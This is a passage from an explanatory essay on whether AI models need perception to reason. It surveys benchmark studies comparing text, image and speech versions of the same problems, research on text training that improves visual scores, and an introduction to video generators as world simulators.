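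Human evidence also suggests that language affects how people use their senses. Lupyan and colleagues cite people with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, who can struggle to see that cherries and bricks are alike in colour. Picking out one shared property and ignoring the rest is a large part of abstract reasoning, and for these patients, having seen many cherries and bricks is not enough. A stroke can damage more than language, however, so the loss of language may not explain the difficulty. Lupyan and colleagues also acknowledge the opposing view of Evelina Fedorenko and her co-workers, who argue that language serves communication and that thought is independent of it, partly because the brain's language network shows little activity during arithmetic and other non-verbal tasks.

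Better visual concepts could most plausibly improve reasoning on spatial problems, since the solver has to represent a layout before drawing conclusions from it. The gains on mazes and maps in training from scratch fit this, as does the drop in performance on viewpoint questions when researchers removed the internal direction that separates text from images. But on Yang and colleagues' visual questions, many of them spatial, the largest VLM in their matched pairs scored less than two points above its text-only partner and about 31 points below people.

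## The same problem given in words, pictures and speech

Most of the comparisons so far are between different models. Researchers can rule out other differences between models by giving one model the same problems in words and as pictures or recordings, then measuring the difference in its scores, called the modality gap. A model that processed pictures and speech accurately and had one general ability to reason would score about the same in each format.

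### One maze, typed and drawn

Here is a small maze in text, with # for a wall, a dot for open floor, S for the start and E for the exit:

```
#####
#S..#
###.#
#E..#
#####
```

A drawing of the same maze would have black squares for walls, white squares for floor, and two coloured squares for the start and the exit. If the question is how many right turns the path takes, the answer is two in both versions, because the path heads right, turns right to go down, then turns right again to go left.

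The two versions are hard for a VLM in different ways. The typed maze is a string in which the square directly below another comes six characters later, counting the line break. The model has to work out vertical neighbours from their positions, and its tokenizer may have merged a whole row of walls into one token. In the drawing, neighbours stay next to each other, but the vision encoder has to encode correctly which squares are black. A model that answers correctly from the text but not from the drawing can evidently count turns, so its difficulty is in reading the maze's layout from the picture.

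*Is A Picture Worth A Thousand Words?* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2024) introduced SpatialEval, the benchmark whose typed mazes and maps showed gains from visual training. To allow comparisons between input forms, it presents each of its four tasks, on maps, mazes, grids and real-world scenes, in three forms, one of them text only. Competitive models of the time did very poorly at spatial reasoning, but they did significantly better when given the picture and the text together. A model that read either version perfectly would gain nothing from seeing the same facts again, so the models must have been misreading at least one of them.

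### Chess boards, molecules, sheet music and graphs

The easiest way to make matched pairs is to screenshot typed questions, but that mostly tests whether a model can read letters in an image. *SEAM* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) instead used four fields that already have both a visual and a text notation. A chess position can be a board diagram or a line of Forsyth-Edwards Notation, which lists the pieces row by row. A molecule can be a structural diagram or a SMILES string, in which ethanol is CCO. A tune can be sheet music or ABC notation. A graph, meaning a set of points joined by lines, can be a drawing or a table of 0s and 1s showing which points are joined.

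Researchers wrote 3,200 four-option questions and gave them to 21 models as text, as a picture and as both. The table shows the percentage of questions that OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 answered correctly.

| Field | GPT-5, text | GPT-5, picture | GPT-5, both | Opus 4.1, text | Opus 4.1, picture | Opus 4.1, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 71.0 | 74.6 | 73.4 | 80.6 | 71.8 | 79.4 |
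| Chemistry | 91.0 | 75.8 | 93.3 | 94.5 | 85.1 | 94.6 |
| Music | 80.6 | 34.3 | 76.4 | 58.1 | 34.8 | 58.0 |
| Graphs | 79.1 | 68.4 | 99.9 | 97.4 | 39.4 | 93.6 |
| All | 80.4 | 63.2 | 85.7 | 82.7 | 57.8 | 81.4 |

Eighteen of the 21 models did better with text. The other three were small models that scored between 29% and 35% in both forms, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The gap varied widely by field. In chess, more than half of the models did better with the board diagram, while on sheet music even the best models were close to guessing.

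Models can also misread text. Tokenizers often cut SMILES strings in places that make no chemical sense, and they tend to treat two adjacent pawns, written PP, as one token. Tang and colleagues reran the chess questions on Qwen2.5-VL-72B with every piece as a separate token. Accuracy barely changed, from 54.2% to 54.0%, perhaps because the model had never trained on text split that way. They also found that models reported nonexistent lines and points in drawings of graphs when the edge of an image patch fell near a crossing.

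Progress in reasoning has not always carried over to pictures. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy on the text versions rose from 66.5% to 80.8%, while accuracy on the pictures fell from 56.0% to 54.5%. OpenAI's models improved on both, gaining 17 points on text and 15 on pictures from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

Tang and colleagues also measured how often a model chose the same option for both versions of a question. Suppose two independent answerers are each right with probability p and otherwise pick one of the three wrong options at random. They agree with probability

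p² + (1 − p)² / 3

where p² covers the cases in which both are right and the rest covers those in which both make the same mistake. Using GPT-5's two accuracies in place of a single p gives 53%. Its answers actually agreed 63% of the time. Some of that excess probably comes from questions that are easy or hard in any form, which leaves little sign that GPT-5 turned both versions into one common representation and reasoned from that.

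GPT-5 scored 99.9% on graph problems when given both the text and the drawing. If it had answered from each form independently and always picked the right answer when either was right, it would have scored about 93%, so it probably checked one form against the other. On the same questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 73.9% with text alone to 47.3% when it also had the drawing.

The two versions aren't perfectly equivalent. For example, the chess notation records whether a player may still castle, which a diagram can't always show. Tang and colleagues think this affects very few questions. They also changed the pictures' resolution, removed the colour and turned them upside down, and scores moved by 3.1% at most.

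### Physics problems with the diagram described or missing

When a problem's diagram contains facts that the text leaves out, researchers can replace the diagram with a description and measure how much of the score remains. *SeePhys* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this with 2,000 illustrated physics problems, from middle school to PhD qualifying exams. Physics experts labelled three quarters of them "vision-essential" because the diagram contains information needed to solve them, such as the layout of a circuit. In the remaining quarter, the text contains all the necessary information.

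Each model answered in four conditions: the question with its diagram, the question with a written caption, the question alone, and a single image containing everything, including the words. These are the percentages for the vision-essential problems.

| Model | Diagram | Caption | Question alone | All in one image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.0 | 40.3 | 32.0 | 21.0 |
| o4-mini | 46.5 | 40.5 | 29.9 | 35.7 |
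| GPT-4.1 | 29.2 | 26.5 | 18.5 | 20.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.9 | 22.8 | 12.3 | 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 18.0 | 16.4 | 12.1 | 9.3 |
| GPT-4o | 17.1 | 15.9 | 10.1 | 12.7 |

The "question alone" scores are surprisingly high. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 32% of the problems without the diagram they supposedly require, and the questions were open-ended, so lucky guesses should be rare. Textbook problems often use standard set-ups that a model trained on enough text can fill in, and some of the problems may have been in the training data. Xiang and colleagues screened for leaks by dropping questions that GPT-4o answered differently with and without web search, but this wouldn't catch a problem that a model had memorised.

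Captions closed about half to four fifths of the performance gap between having no diagram and seeing it. They could not have closed all of it, because o4-mini wrote the captions and anything it misread or left out was lost to every model. Even o4-mini scored six points lower with its own captions than with the diagrams, perhaps because a description written in advance can't include every detail the solution will need.

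DeepSeek-R1, a text-only model, scored 42.2% on the full benchmark using the captions. It trailed Gemini 2.5 Pro (54.9%) and o4-mini (51.9%) but beat three weaker reasoners, GPT-4.1 (35.3%), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (34.6%) and GPT-4o (21.9%), all of which saw the diagrams.

Xiang and colleagues stress that diagrams helped most models even when the text contained everything, and suggest that a diagram helps a model grasp abstract concepts. But the effect was usually small. On these problems, o4-mini scored 68.4% with the diagram and 66.7% without it, and GPT-4.1 did no better with it. The exceptions were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 53.8% with the diagram and 23.6% without it, and o3-mini, which scored 62.4% and 44.0%. Because the texts were complete, gaps that large seem more likely to come from a quirk, such as declining to answer when a question refers to a missing figure, than from a failure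 of understanding.

Putting the words and diagram into a single image had a bigger effect on the same problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 68.6% with typed text alone to 39.6%, and GPT-4.1's fell from 54.2% to 28.2%. The physics and wording were unchanged, but the models had to read the words from a picture.

### Misreading a picture or reasoning badly about it

A model can get a pictured problem wrong because it misperceives the picture, or because it perceives it correctly but reasons worse than it would from text, and the score alone doesn't show which happened.

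One approach is to read the model's working. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about images, in *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization*. They traced 51.3% of its errors to perception, such as misreading a curve or a stem-and-leaf plot. After a misreading, the later steps were often logical but led to a wrong answer. The remaining errors, almost half, had other causes.

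They also took seeing and reasoning apart physically. Qwen2.5-VL models of four sizes described the images in a set of visual reasoning problems, and a single text-only model, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, answered from the descriptions. Its accuracy rose with the size of the model doing the describing:

| Parameters of the captioning model | 3 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion | 72 billion |
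|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the text-only reasoner | 66.1% | 70.4% | 75.1% | 75.3% |

The reasoner stayed the same, so the nine-point rise came from better descriptions. The plateau between 32 and 72 billion parameters suggests that the remaining quarter of the problems were too hard for the reasoner or depended on details that no description included. However, Tu and colleagues define their captioning model as one that receives the question along with the image, so a larger captioning model could work out part of the solution and put it in the description.

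Tu and colleagues then built the idea into training. Their method, CapPO, uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct final answers, and adds a penalty whenever the model answers differently from an image than from a good caption of it:

L_cap = E[ D_KL( π(o | i, q) ‖ π(o | c, q) ) ]

Here π(o | i, q) is the probability the model gives to a response o after seeing image i and question q, and c is the caption. D_KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and E is the average over training questions. The penalty falls to zero when the image and its caption lead the model to the same response. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 6.0 points on mathematical benchmarks and 2.4 on general ones. These gains are measured against the original model, so they include whatever reinforcement learning would have achieved without captions.

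If misperception is the main problem, longer reasoning should help less as more of the problem moves into the picture. Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, tested this using MathVerse, which has five versions of each geometry-style problem. They run from a full written statement beside the diagram to a diagram that contains the whole question. The researchers recorded each model's answer before and after it reasoned step by step, and calculated

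net gain = (share of wrong answers corrected) − (share of right answers spoiled)

If a model starts with 50 right and 50 wrong, then corrects 20 of the wrong ones (0.4) and spoils 5 of the right ones (0.1), its net gain is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. For the Qwen3-VL models trained to reason, net gain was highest on the text-heavy version and shrank steadily towards the version with no text, as the misperception account predicts. But the InternVL3.5 reasoning models gained slightly more on the picture-heavy versions, so the pattern depends on the model. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues caution that net gain measures correction, not visual ability.

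In one study, models tended to settle on an answer within the first few steps and then reinforce it in later ones. When the researchers added a misleading written hint to the prompt of a problem that the picture fully specified, the hint consistently influenced the models. Misperception therefore can't be the whole explanation, because the models also favour words over what they see.

Researchers can also ask an easy question about a picture before a hard one. *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models* (Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues, 2023) tested five early VLMs, including GPT-4V and Claude 3, on photographs of wooden block towers. Most could name the background colour, and GPT-4V and Claude 3 could also list the blocks' colours from top to bottom. GPT-4V was only slightly better than chance at judging whether the tower would stay up, and Claude 3 was not reliably better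 than chance, while people were right about 66% of the time. The models' errors could still come from perception rather than physical reasoning, because stability depends on how far each block overhangs the one below, and a model can name every colour without detecting the overhangs.

### Words hidden in pictures

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in the position paper *Reasoning After Perception Means Reasoning Without Vision*, blame the order of operations. They argue that a typical VLM processes the image once, compresses it into a form suited to a language model, and does all its reasoning afterwards. Encoders trained to match images to captions keep details that captions mention, such as a cat on a table, but lose others, such as whether two line segments cross. Later reasoning cannot recover the lost details.

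They formalise this by splitting the error in a model's answer into two parts:

error ≤ L × (ε_enc + ε_proj)

Here ε_enc is the information the vision encoder fails to capture, and ε_proj is the information lost in the adapter, the small layer that converts the encoder's output for the language model. L measures how sensitive the task is to these losses. They argue that ε_proj is above zero for any task that depends on fine geometry, because the adapter gives images with the same meaning but different geometry nearly the same representation.

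The Turing Eye Test has 490 images: words hidden in detailed scenes, distorted three-dimensional characters, colour-blindness plates, and invented glyphs that fuse several Chinese characters. Fifteen models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o1, scored at or near zero. Giving a model 32 attempts per image barely helped, and worked examples barely helped most of the models.

Gao and colleagues then trained separate parts of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model on three of the four kinds of image. Training only the vision encoder raised accuracy from zero to 86.7% on the hidden words, 94.0% on the distorted characters and 87.3% on the colour plates. Training only the language model or only the adapter left every score below 2%.

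This is convincing evidence that the fault lies in the encoder, but it also weakens the broader argument. In the successful run, the adapter and the language model were unchanged, and the model still began reasoning only after the image had been encoded. The old adapter passed the information on once the encoder supplied it, so ε_proj can't have been the obstacle for these images. Gao and colleagues themselves raise a better objection, that the improvement didn't carry over to images in other visual styles. The encoder seems to have learned these kinds of picture rather than a general skill. Gao and colleagues want models that can return to the image partway through their reasoning, and some newer systems come closer to this by sketching as they go.

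Reading a concealed word also takes hardly any reasoning, so the test shows that the models failed to perceive the words, but not how well they would have reasoned if they had. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the zeros are not evidence about today's best systems. The same applies to the more realistic *SpatiaLab* (2026), which has 1,400 questions about depth, orientation, navigation and the like in everyday scenes. With open-ended answers, the best model it tested was GPT-5-mini, the smaller version of a 2025 model, which scored 40.9%. People scored 64.9%, so the benchmark is harder than "elementary" suggests.

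Gao and colleagues sort visual tests by how easily words can replace the picture, and they put ARC-AGI-2 at the easy end. Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Each square's colour can be typed as a digit without losing information, so a text-only model can attempt the puzzle. The typed and pictured versions still differ in the way the two mazes do. A vertical stripe is obvious in the picture but spread over several rows of digits in the text, while exact positions and counts are easier to get from the digits. A high score on the typed version is evidence of rule-finding, but a low score on the pictured version could be a failure to see the grid.

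### Spoken questions and the time to answer

Speech has produced the largest gaps, but for a different reason. In *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) turned 2,931 questions from existing text benchmarks into speech. They dropped questions that needed a diagram or too much memory, spelled out numbers and symbols as people say them, and had software read the result aloud. The questions cover competition mathematics, graduate-level science, facts, web research and finding details in long documents. On mathematics, OpenAI's voice model GPT-realtime scored 6.1%, while GPT-5 scored 74.8% in text.

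Lin and colleagues point out that current voice models transcribe speech with near-human accuracy, and they attribute the models' weaker reasoning to the demands of conversation. A text model can draft and revise an answer before showing it, but a voice assistant has to start talking almost at once and can't take back what it has said.

| System | Medium | Seconds to first response | Mathematics | Average of all five areas |
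|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-realtime | speech | 2.7 | 6.1 | 11.3 |
| GPT-4o | text | 1.0 | 10.4 | 16.5 |
| GPT-5, low effort | text | 4.5 | 74.8 | 51.7 |
| GPT-5, high effort | text | 35.9 | 63.5 | 54.0 |
| LiveAnswer | speech, with GPT-5 reasoning in text | 10.5 | 59.1 | 27.0 |

GPT-4o, a text model built to answer quickly, within about a second, did nearly as badly on the mathematics as the voice model, GPT-realtime. GPT-5, a text model built to reason before it replies, scored 69 points above GPT-realtime and 64 above GPT-4o. That leaves about four points on mathematics, and five on average, that could be due to speech. Lin and colleagues say their comparison of commercial systems can't isolate the effect of the medium. They left voice models with typed input out of their baseline because these are also built for speed.

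Lin and colleagues built LiveAnswer to test whether separating thinking from talking would help. Software transcribes the question, GPT-5 works on it in text, and another language model turns the reasoning into speech as it arrives. This raised the mathematics score to 59.1%, ten times the voice model's, but added a ten-second wait. Lin and colleagues call the remaining 15.7-point gap with GPT-5 a persistent penalty. They attribute most of it to the narrating model, which introduced contradictions and also failed on tasks that need an exact string of text. But the mathematics set has only 115 problems, so the gap amounts to 18 problems, which is not much larger than the 11-point drop in GPT-5's own score when it was set to think harder.

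Lin and colleagues also argue that more thinking time doesn't fix voice models. Their evidence is Audio Flamingo 3, an open model. Its thinking mode made it wait 15 seconds instead of 2.4, and its average score went from 1.7% to 1.5%. But the model solved none of the mathematics problems in either mode, so it is a poor test of the claim. The contrast between GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggests that extra time helps a model that has learned to use it.

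### What the gap can tell a grounding theorist

The modality gap is the difference between one model's scores on two versions of a question, while the effect of visual training is the difference between two models' scores on the same question. Neither determines the other. A VLM could read diagrams poorly and still be better at typed mazes because it trained on pictures, as Wu and colleagues' results suggest. Another VLM could score equally well on both versions by converting every picture into an accurate description and then applying reasoning it learned entirely from text. So a wide gap doesn't show that the model learned nothing from images, and a gap that closes from one generation to the next doesn't show that visual training has begun to improve reasoning.

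The gap undermines the common assumption that a model is grounded because it accepts images. Tang and colleagues suppose that a human chemist might well prefer the diagram of a molecule, and would make sense of a SMILES string by sketching it, on paper or mentally. Most of the models they tested did better with the string. They attribute this to late fusion, in which an encoder and an adapter process the images and add noise before the language model receives them. Harnad could reply, as with other late-fusion results, that these models were never grounded.

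He would have more trouble explaining why the models often reasoned well about the molecule, the graph or the circuit once they had the facts in words, and why a text-only model working from captions beat several multimodal models. Whatever grounding contributes to thought, the models didn't need much of it while solving these problems. The exception would be problems whose decisive facts are hard to put into words, and captions did fall short on those.

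The method makes that exception hard to study, because the problems with exact equivalents in text are those whose pictures are already a notation. A structural formula or a page of sheet music is a set of conventional marks, which Bender and Koller would call form, and seeing one is very different from smelling ethanol or hearing the tune. A photograph of a crowded kitchen is closer to what grounding theorists have in mind, but no text is equivalent to it. Someone has to choose which facts to write down, and that person then does the perceiving for the model.

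## How training on text improves vision

Grounding theories predict that perception supports language, but in Tong and colleagues' training runs, text helped vision more than vision helped text. Other studies have found that text helps vision both before and after a model can accept images. The text a language model is first trained on affects how well it later handles images, and further training on written problems can raise its visual scores.

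### Sixteen models that each read one kind of text

Han, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, trained 16 language models from scratch, each with 3 billion parameters. They trained each one on 30 billion tokens of a single kind of text, such as code, mathematics, academic papers, literature, food writing or general web pages. They then attached a vision encoder to each model, trained a small adapter on a million captioned images, and tuned the model on 3.5 million instructions, 2 million of which came with pictures. Since this visual training was identical for all 16 models, the differences in their visual scores should come from the text.

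The tests were 16 public benchmarks in four groups. "General" covers everyday questions about photographs, "Knowledge" covers science and mathematics problems with an image, "OCR and Chart" covers reading words and charts, and "Vision-Centric" covers counting, depth and visual puzzles. Models trained on code, mathematics, academic papers, or text about arts or food did best on the "Vision-Centric" group, all scoring above 42%. The model trained on web pages did best on the "General" and "OCR and Chart" groups. It was also the best at identifying objects in photographs, especially small ones.

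To separate the influences, Han and colleagues had another language model label passages from all the sources as reasoning (code, mathematics or science), description of the visual world, both or neither. They then varied the share of each kind from 0% to 100%. Visual scores kept rising until reasoning text made up about 75% of the mixture. Some description of the visual world was crucial, but adding more soon stopped helping. They conclude that a model learns to reason about images mostly from reasoning text, while its perception comes from a broad range of text, the vision encoder and later training on images.

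The effects are small, however. In a search over mixtures with 50% to 85% reasoning text, the average visual score ranged only from 30.7% to 32.7%, and Han and colleagues used one random seed throughout. Their largest test also fits the conclusion poorly. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each, one with a mixture chosen for language skills and the other with more reasoning text.

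| Visual tests | 33% reasoning text | 52% reasoning text |
|---|---|---|
| General | 46.9 | 49.6 |
| Knowledge | 28.4 | 29.0 |
| OCR and Chart | 21.5 | 23.6 |
| Vision-Centric | 46.3 | 46.6 |
| All 16 benchmarks | 37.3 | 38.6 |

The gains were under a point on the Knowledge and Vision-Centric groups and more than two points on the groups that depend most on perception. If reasoning text mainly improved visual reasoning, the Knowledge and Vision-Centric groups should have gained the most. The model trained on more reasoning text was also better at predicting ordinary text, so it may just have been a better language model overall.

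Han and colleagues also asked the smaller models to explain their answers to visual questions, and had another language model judge the explanations. As the share of code in their training text rose from 0% to 100%, the proportion it judged logically sound roughly doubled but remained low, rising from 4.5% to 9.5%.

### Reinforcement learning on written problems

The French company Mistral found a larger effect later in training. In *Magistral* (2025), it took models that already accepted images and trained them with reinforcement learning on about 38,000 mathematics problems and 35,000 programming problems, all in text. Scores on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with pictures, rose by 5 points to 70%, although Mistral had expected that a long period without images might damage the models' visual abilities.

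MMMU-Pro is a harder version of the test that excludes questions text-only models could answer. After training on text alone, the model's score on the standard form rose by 4.4 points to 57.9%. On another form, where the model has to read the whole question from the image, its score rose by 12 points to 52.1%. The training therefore narrowed the modality gap between the two forms from about 13 points to about 6.

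Mistral saw the largest gains on science questions that need reasoning in words, but the model also began to reason at length on every other kind of question. This may explain the 12 points, since a model that writes out its reasoning can copy the question from the image before solving it and detect when it has misread something.

Gains from text training can be limited to some visual tasks. Son, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought*, trained models on 260,000 Korean questions with long worked answers that switch between English and Korean. One of the models, Google's Gemma 3 12B, accepts images, but the training included none. It improved on two Korean visual tests that require reasoning, one in science and mathematics and the other in common sense. It improved little or not at all on K-Viscuit, whose questions mostly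 ask for facts about what a picture shows.

The same model's gains on written tests appeared in the same areas as its visual gains. Its score on Korean competition mathematics rose from 28.1% to 46.1%, while its score on a test of Korean language and culture slipped from 69.8% to 68.8%. This pattern counts against the idea that the model had merely become better at reading Korean, because that should have helped on K-Viscuit too. But this evidence comes from one model and three visual tests.

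Engineers now use this transfer deliberately. *VOLD* (2025) describes a way to transfer reasoning skills from a text-only model to a vision-language model using only text as training data. In *Selective Transfer of RL Updates for Visual Reasoning*, Ji, Wan and colleagues (2026) transfer these skills without further training. They calculate how reinforcement learning changed a language model's parameters, keep the main directions of that change, and add them to the language part of a vision-language model. This worked better than adding the whole change in 12 of 15 comparisons, and arbitrary changes of similar size did not produce the same gains.

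### Perception, reasoning and a remainder

When a model scores higher on visual problems, it may be seeing better, reasoning better or combining the two better. *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (Chung, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test to separate these possibilities in multimodal language models (MLLMs). The test has 926 geometry problems, each based on a formal list of facts, such as that two segments are equal or that an angle measures 65 degrees. Software uses the list to produce a diagram, a written description containing the same facts, and about seven simple two-option questions about the diagram, such as which three points lie on one line. The main question omits any fact the diagram shows, so that a model can't ignore the diagram.

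A model that gets the pictured problem wrong then falls into one of four groups:

| Simple questions about the diagram | Same problem in words | Where the error is placed |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Solves | Perception |
| Passes | Fails | Reasoning |
| Fails | Fails | Perception and reasoning |
| Passes | Solves | Remainder |

The remainder contains cases where the model can read every fact from the diagram and solve the problem from a description, but fails when it has to do both. Chung and colleagues define it only as what the other tests leave unexplained, so it could include trouble locating the relevant part of a diagram as well as trouble combining facts.

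Chung and colleagues compared versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that other teams had trained in different ways. Models trained further on long written solutions, without images, improved mainly on the written problems but also got better at the simple questions about diagrams. They suggest that the models had learned to reconsider a first impression. "Wait" appeared more often in the models' working for answers that had become correct after the training than for answers that were correct all along. That fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because harder questions may prompt more second thoughts whether or not they help.

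Reinforcement learning on problems with pictures improved perception and reasoning together, often on the same problems. It did little to reduce the remaining errors, in which a model passes separate tests of perception and reasoning but still gets the pictured problem wrong. These made up a growing share of all errors, partly because of how they are defined. When a model learns to pass both tests on a problem but still gets the pictured version wrong, its error moves into this group even though the model has not become worse at combining perception and reasoning.

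Chung and colleagues note that only geometry allows such exact control. They also note that the models they compared differ in both data and training method, so differences between them can't be attributed to the method alone.

### Real transfer or text problems in disguise

The asymmetry could mean that models learn reasoning mainly from language and then apply it to whatever facts the vision encoder supplies. It could also mean that many visual benchmarks are text problems with a picture attached, in which case a better score is weak evidence of better vision.

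Han and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for the sceptical reading. In what they call blind tuning, they first trained their 7-billion-parameter models on the visual instructions without the images, then trained them normally with images. The blind stage raised scores on the Knowledge group by about 2 points and lowered scores on OCR and Chart by up to a point. In that stage, the models can only have learned the format of the questions and how to guess answers from the wording, yet their overall score rose by about a point. Han and colleagues also asked well-known chatbots questions about nonexistent images. Many picked an answer anyway, and Claude Opus 4.1 described a street with buildings and trees.

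Familiar pictures can inflate scores too. Vision-R1, one of the models in Chung and colleagues' comparison, was trained on problems with pictures. It scored 9.8 points higher than the original Qwen model on geometry problems with their published diagrams, but only 2.8 points higher when software redrew the diagrams from the same facts.

*What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) measures vision by replacing images with black rectangles and counting a question only if the model answers correctly with the real image and wrongly with the black one. Across three families of models, average benchmark scores rose at every stage of training, while neither this measure nor accuracy on written mathematics rose steadily. That is a good reason to distrust averages. But the vision measure is also flawed, because a model's score falls if it gets better at working out answers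 without the image, even if it sees as well as before.

Other findings are hard to explain by saying that the test problems can be solved from text alone. Mistral's training raised scores on MMMU-Pro, which excludes questions that text-only models could answer. Han and colleagues repeated their mixture experiment with three vision encoders, two of which had learned from images without any text. For all three, scores on reasoning-heavy tests rose similarly with the share of reasoning text. Li and colleagues found that after reinforcement learning, models paid more attention to the image while reasoning, specifically in the middle and later layers. Keeping those layers fixed during training removed most of the gains. The early layers, which handle simple recognition, mattered much less.

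Some of the gain therefore seems to come from guessing based on the wording, and some from better reasoning about facts the model took from the picture, much as DeepSeek-R1 could solve physics problems from captions. Repeating Mistral's before-and-after comparison with the images blacked out would show how much each contributes. If the 5-point gain on MMMU remained, little of it would come from vision.

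A more mundane explanation for the asymmetry is also possible: text provides better training problems. *VOLD* points out that reasoning data are easy to collect for mathematics and programming but hard to collect for pictures. Chung and colleagues compare two training sets. In the one with pictures, solutions average about 820 tokens and 96% pass a check for correctness. In the text-only one, solutions are ten times as long and 75% pass, which suggests that the problems are much harder. Nobody has yet trained a model on visual problems as plentiful and difficult as the written ones, so these results show that current models did not need to learn reasoning from images, but not that it would be impossible.

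### Whether text already carries perception

A grounding theorist can reply that the models still relied on perception indirectly, because they learned from text written by people who can see and touch the world. Han and colleagues offer a version of this idea. They draw on Huh and colleagues' convergence hypothesis to suggest that a strong enough model can recover the structure of the world from text alone. They cite work in which text-only models wrote code that drew objects and scenes, and vision models trained on those drawings could then handle real photographs.

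The reply explains some of the results well. Models needed at least some description of the visual world, and training on varied text helped them recognise objects. Their internal representations also became more like those of vision models as the share of reasoning text rose to 75%, but the similarity fell at 100%. Han and colleagues suspect that a model trained only on reasoning text lacks the ordinary words to match with images.

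Second-hand perception is a weaker explanation for reasoning. By the study's labels, only 3.7% of code passages and 8.0% of mathematical ones describe anything visual, compared with 26.9% of web pages and 33.5% of literature. If second-hand perception prepared a model to reason about images, code and mathematics should have been among the worst sources. A theorist could answer that people abstracted number and shape from things they had seen and counted. That may be true, but it makes every text perceptual, so no choice of training text could test the claim.

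The reply also concedes a lot. People who could see wrote Harnad's Chinese dictionary too, and he still thought nobody could learn a first language from it. The reply is also hard to reconcile with Bisk and colleagues' argument from reporting bias. If text does carry enough perception to support reasoning, meaning may still have begun in perception, but a system doesn't need its own senses to reason well. The prediction that text-only models will stall depends on the claim that a system does need them.

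## Video generators as world simulators and problem solvers

Unlike a text-only language model, a video generator learns mostly from how scenes look and move. If learning from video teaches a system to reason, the effect should appear in video generators. Some researchers think it does, and report generators that keep track of hidden objects, solve mazes and write out solutions to arithmetic problems on screen. These results are hard to interpret because most commercial generators also contain a language model, which reads the user's prompt and often rewrites it before the video is generated.

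### From noise to frames

An eight-second clip at 24 frames a second and 1280 by 720 pixels contains about 530 million colour values. To make this manageable, a separate network called an autoencoder compresses the clip in space and time into a much smaller grid of numbers, which it can turn back into video. Software cuts the grid into blocks, each covering a small patch of the picture for a few frames. The main network, usually a Transformer, treats these blocks as tokens.

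During training, engineers add random noise to the compressed clip, and the network learns to remove it. In a common version called flow matching, the noisy clip is

z_t = (1 − t)z + tε

and the training loss is

L = E[ ‖v_θ(z_t, t, c) − (ε − z)‖² ]

z is the compressed clip, and ε is a grid of random noise of the same size. The noise level t runs from 0 (the clean clip) to 1 (pure noise) and is drawn at random each time during training. The condition c is usually a caption that a language model has turned into vectors, sometimes with a starting image. v_θ is the output of the network with parameters θ. The target ε − z, called the velocity, is the direction from the clip to the noise. The squared double bars add up the squared errors over the grid, and E averages over clips, noise and noise levels.

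Suppose one number in the clip is 2, the noise there is −1 and t is 0.25. The network receives 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × (−1) = 1.25 and should output −1 − 2 = −3. Moving back by 0.25 of that velocity gives 1.25 + 0.75 = 2, the original value. To make a new video, the generator starts from pure noise and takes many small steps like this, conditioned on the prompt. Most generators refine all the frames together, so the last frame forms at the same time as the first.

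A network that has learned how objects hold together will remove noise better, so the loss encourages some knowledge of the world. But the loss gives equal weight to errors in every part of the picture. A cup that sinks through a table for half a second affects fewer blocks than the wallpaper does, so a generator can have a low loss and still make mistakes that any viewer would notice.

### OpenAI's claim for Sora

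OpenAI announced its video generator Sora in February 2024 with a technical report by Brooks, Peebles and colleagues, *Video generation models as world simulators*. They argued that scaling up video generators is a promising route to general-purpose simulators of the physical world. Their evidence was a set of sample videos. When the camera moved, people and scenery kept consistent positions in three-dimensional space. People and animals often looked the same after being hidden or leaving the frame, a form of object permanence. Sora could also show simple interactions, such as a painter leaving strokes that stayed on the canvas or a man leaving bite marks in a burger. Nobody had programmed rules about space or objects into Sora, and Brooks and colleagues attributed these abilities to scale.

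Brooks and colleagues also listed failures. Sora got the physics of many basic interactions wrong, such as glass shattering, and food did not always change after someone ate it. Long videos could lose coherence, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere. They gave no success rates, so readers could not tell whether the good samples or the bad ones were typical. They also used GPT to expand users' short prompts into detailed captions, which matters when people give generators problems to solve.

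Sora set off a debate about whether video generators are world models, according to *World Models*, a survey of the field by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026).

### What a film can leave out

Yue, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating the Visual World with Artificial Intelligence*, describe a video generator as a world model joined to a renderer:

S_{t+1} = F(S_t, I_t)

V_{t+1} = R(S_{t+1})

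S_t is the state of the world at time t, such as each object's position and motion, and I_t is whatever acts on it. F computes the next state, and R renders it as the frame V. The split between F and R is conceptual, because a real generator is a single network whose state is implicit. Researchers therefore can't test F separately and have to infer it from the videos.

A film only needs convincing frames. If a ball rolls behind a sofa, a film can bring it out at any speed or cut to another shot. A simulator has to bring it out where and when its speed implies, and keep it hidden if someone has put a box in its way. It also has to handle actions. Zidan and colleagues define a world model as a system that predicts

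p_θ(s_{t+1}, o_{t+1}, r_t | s_t, a_t)

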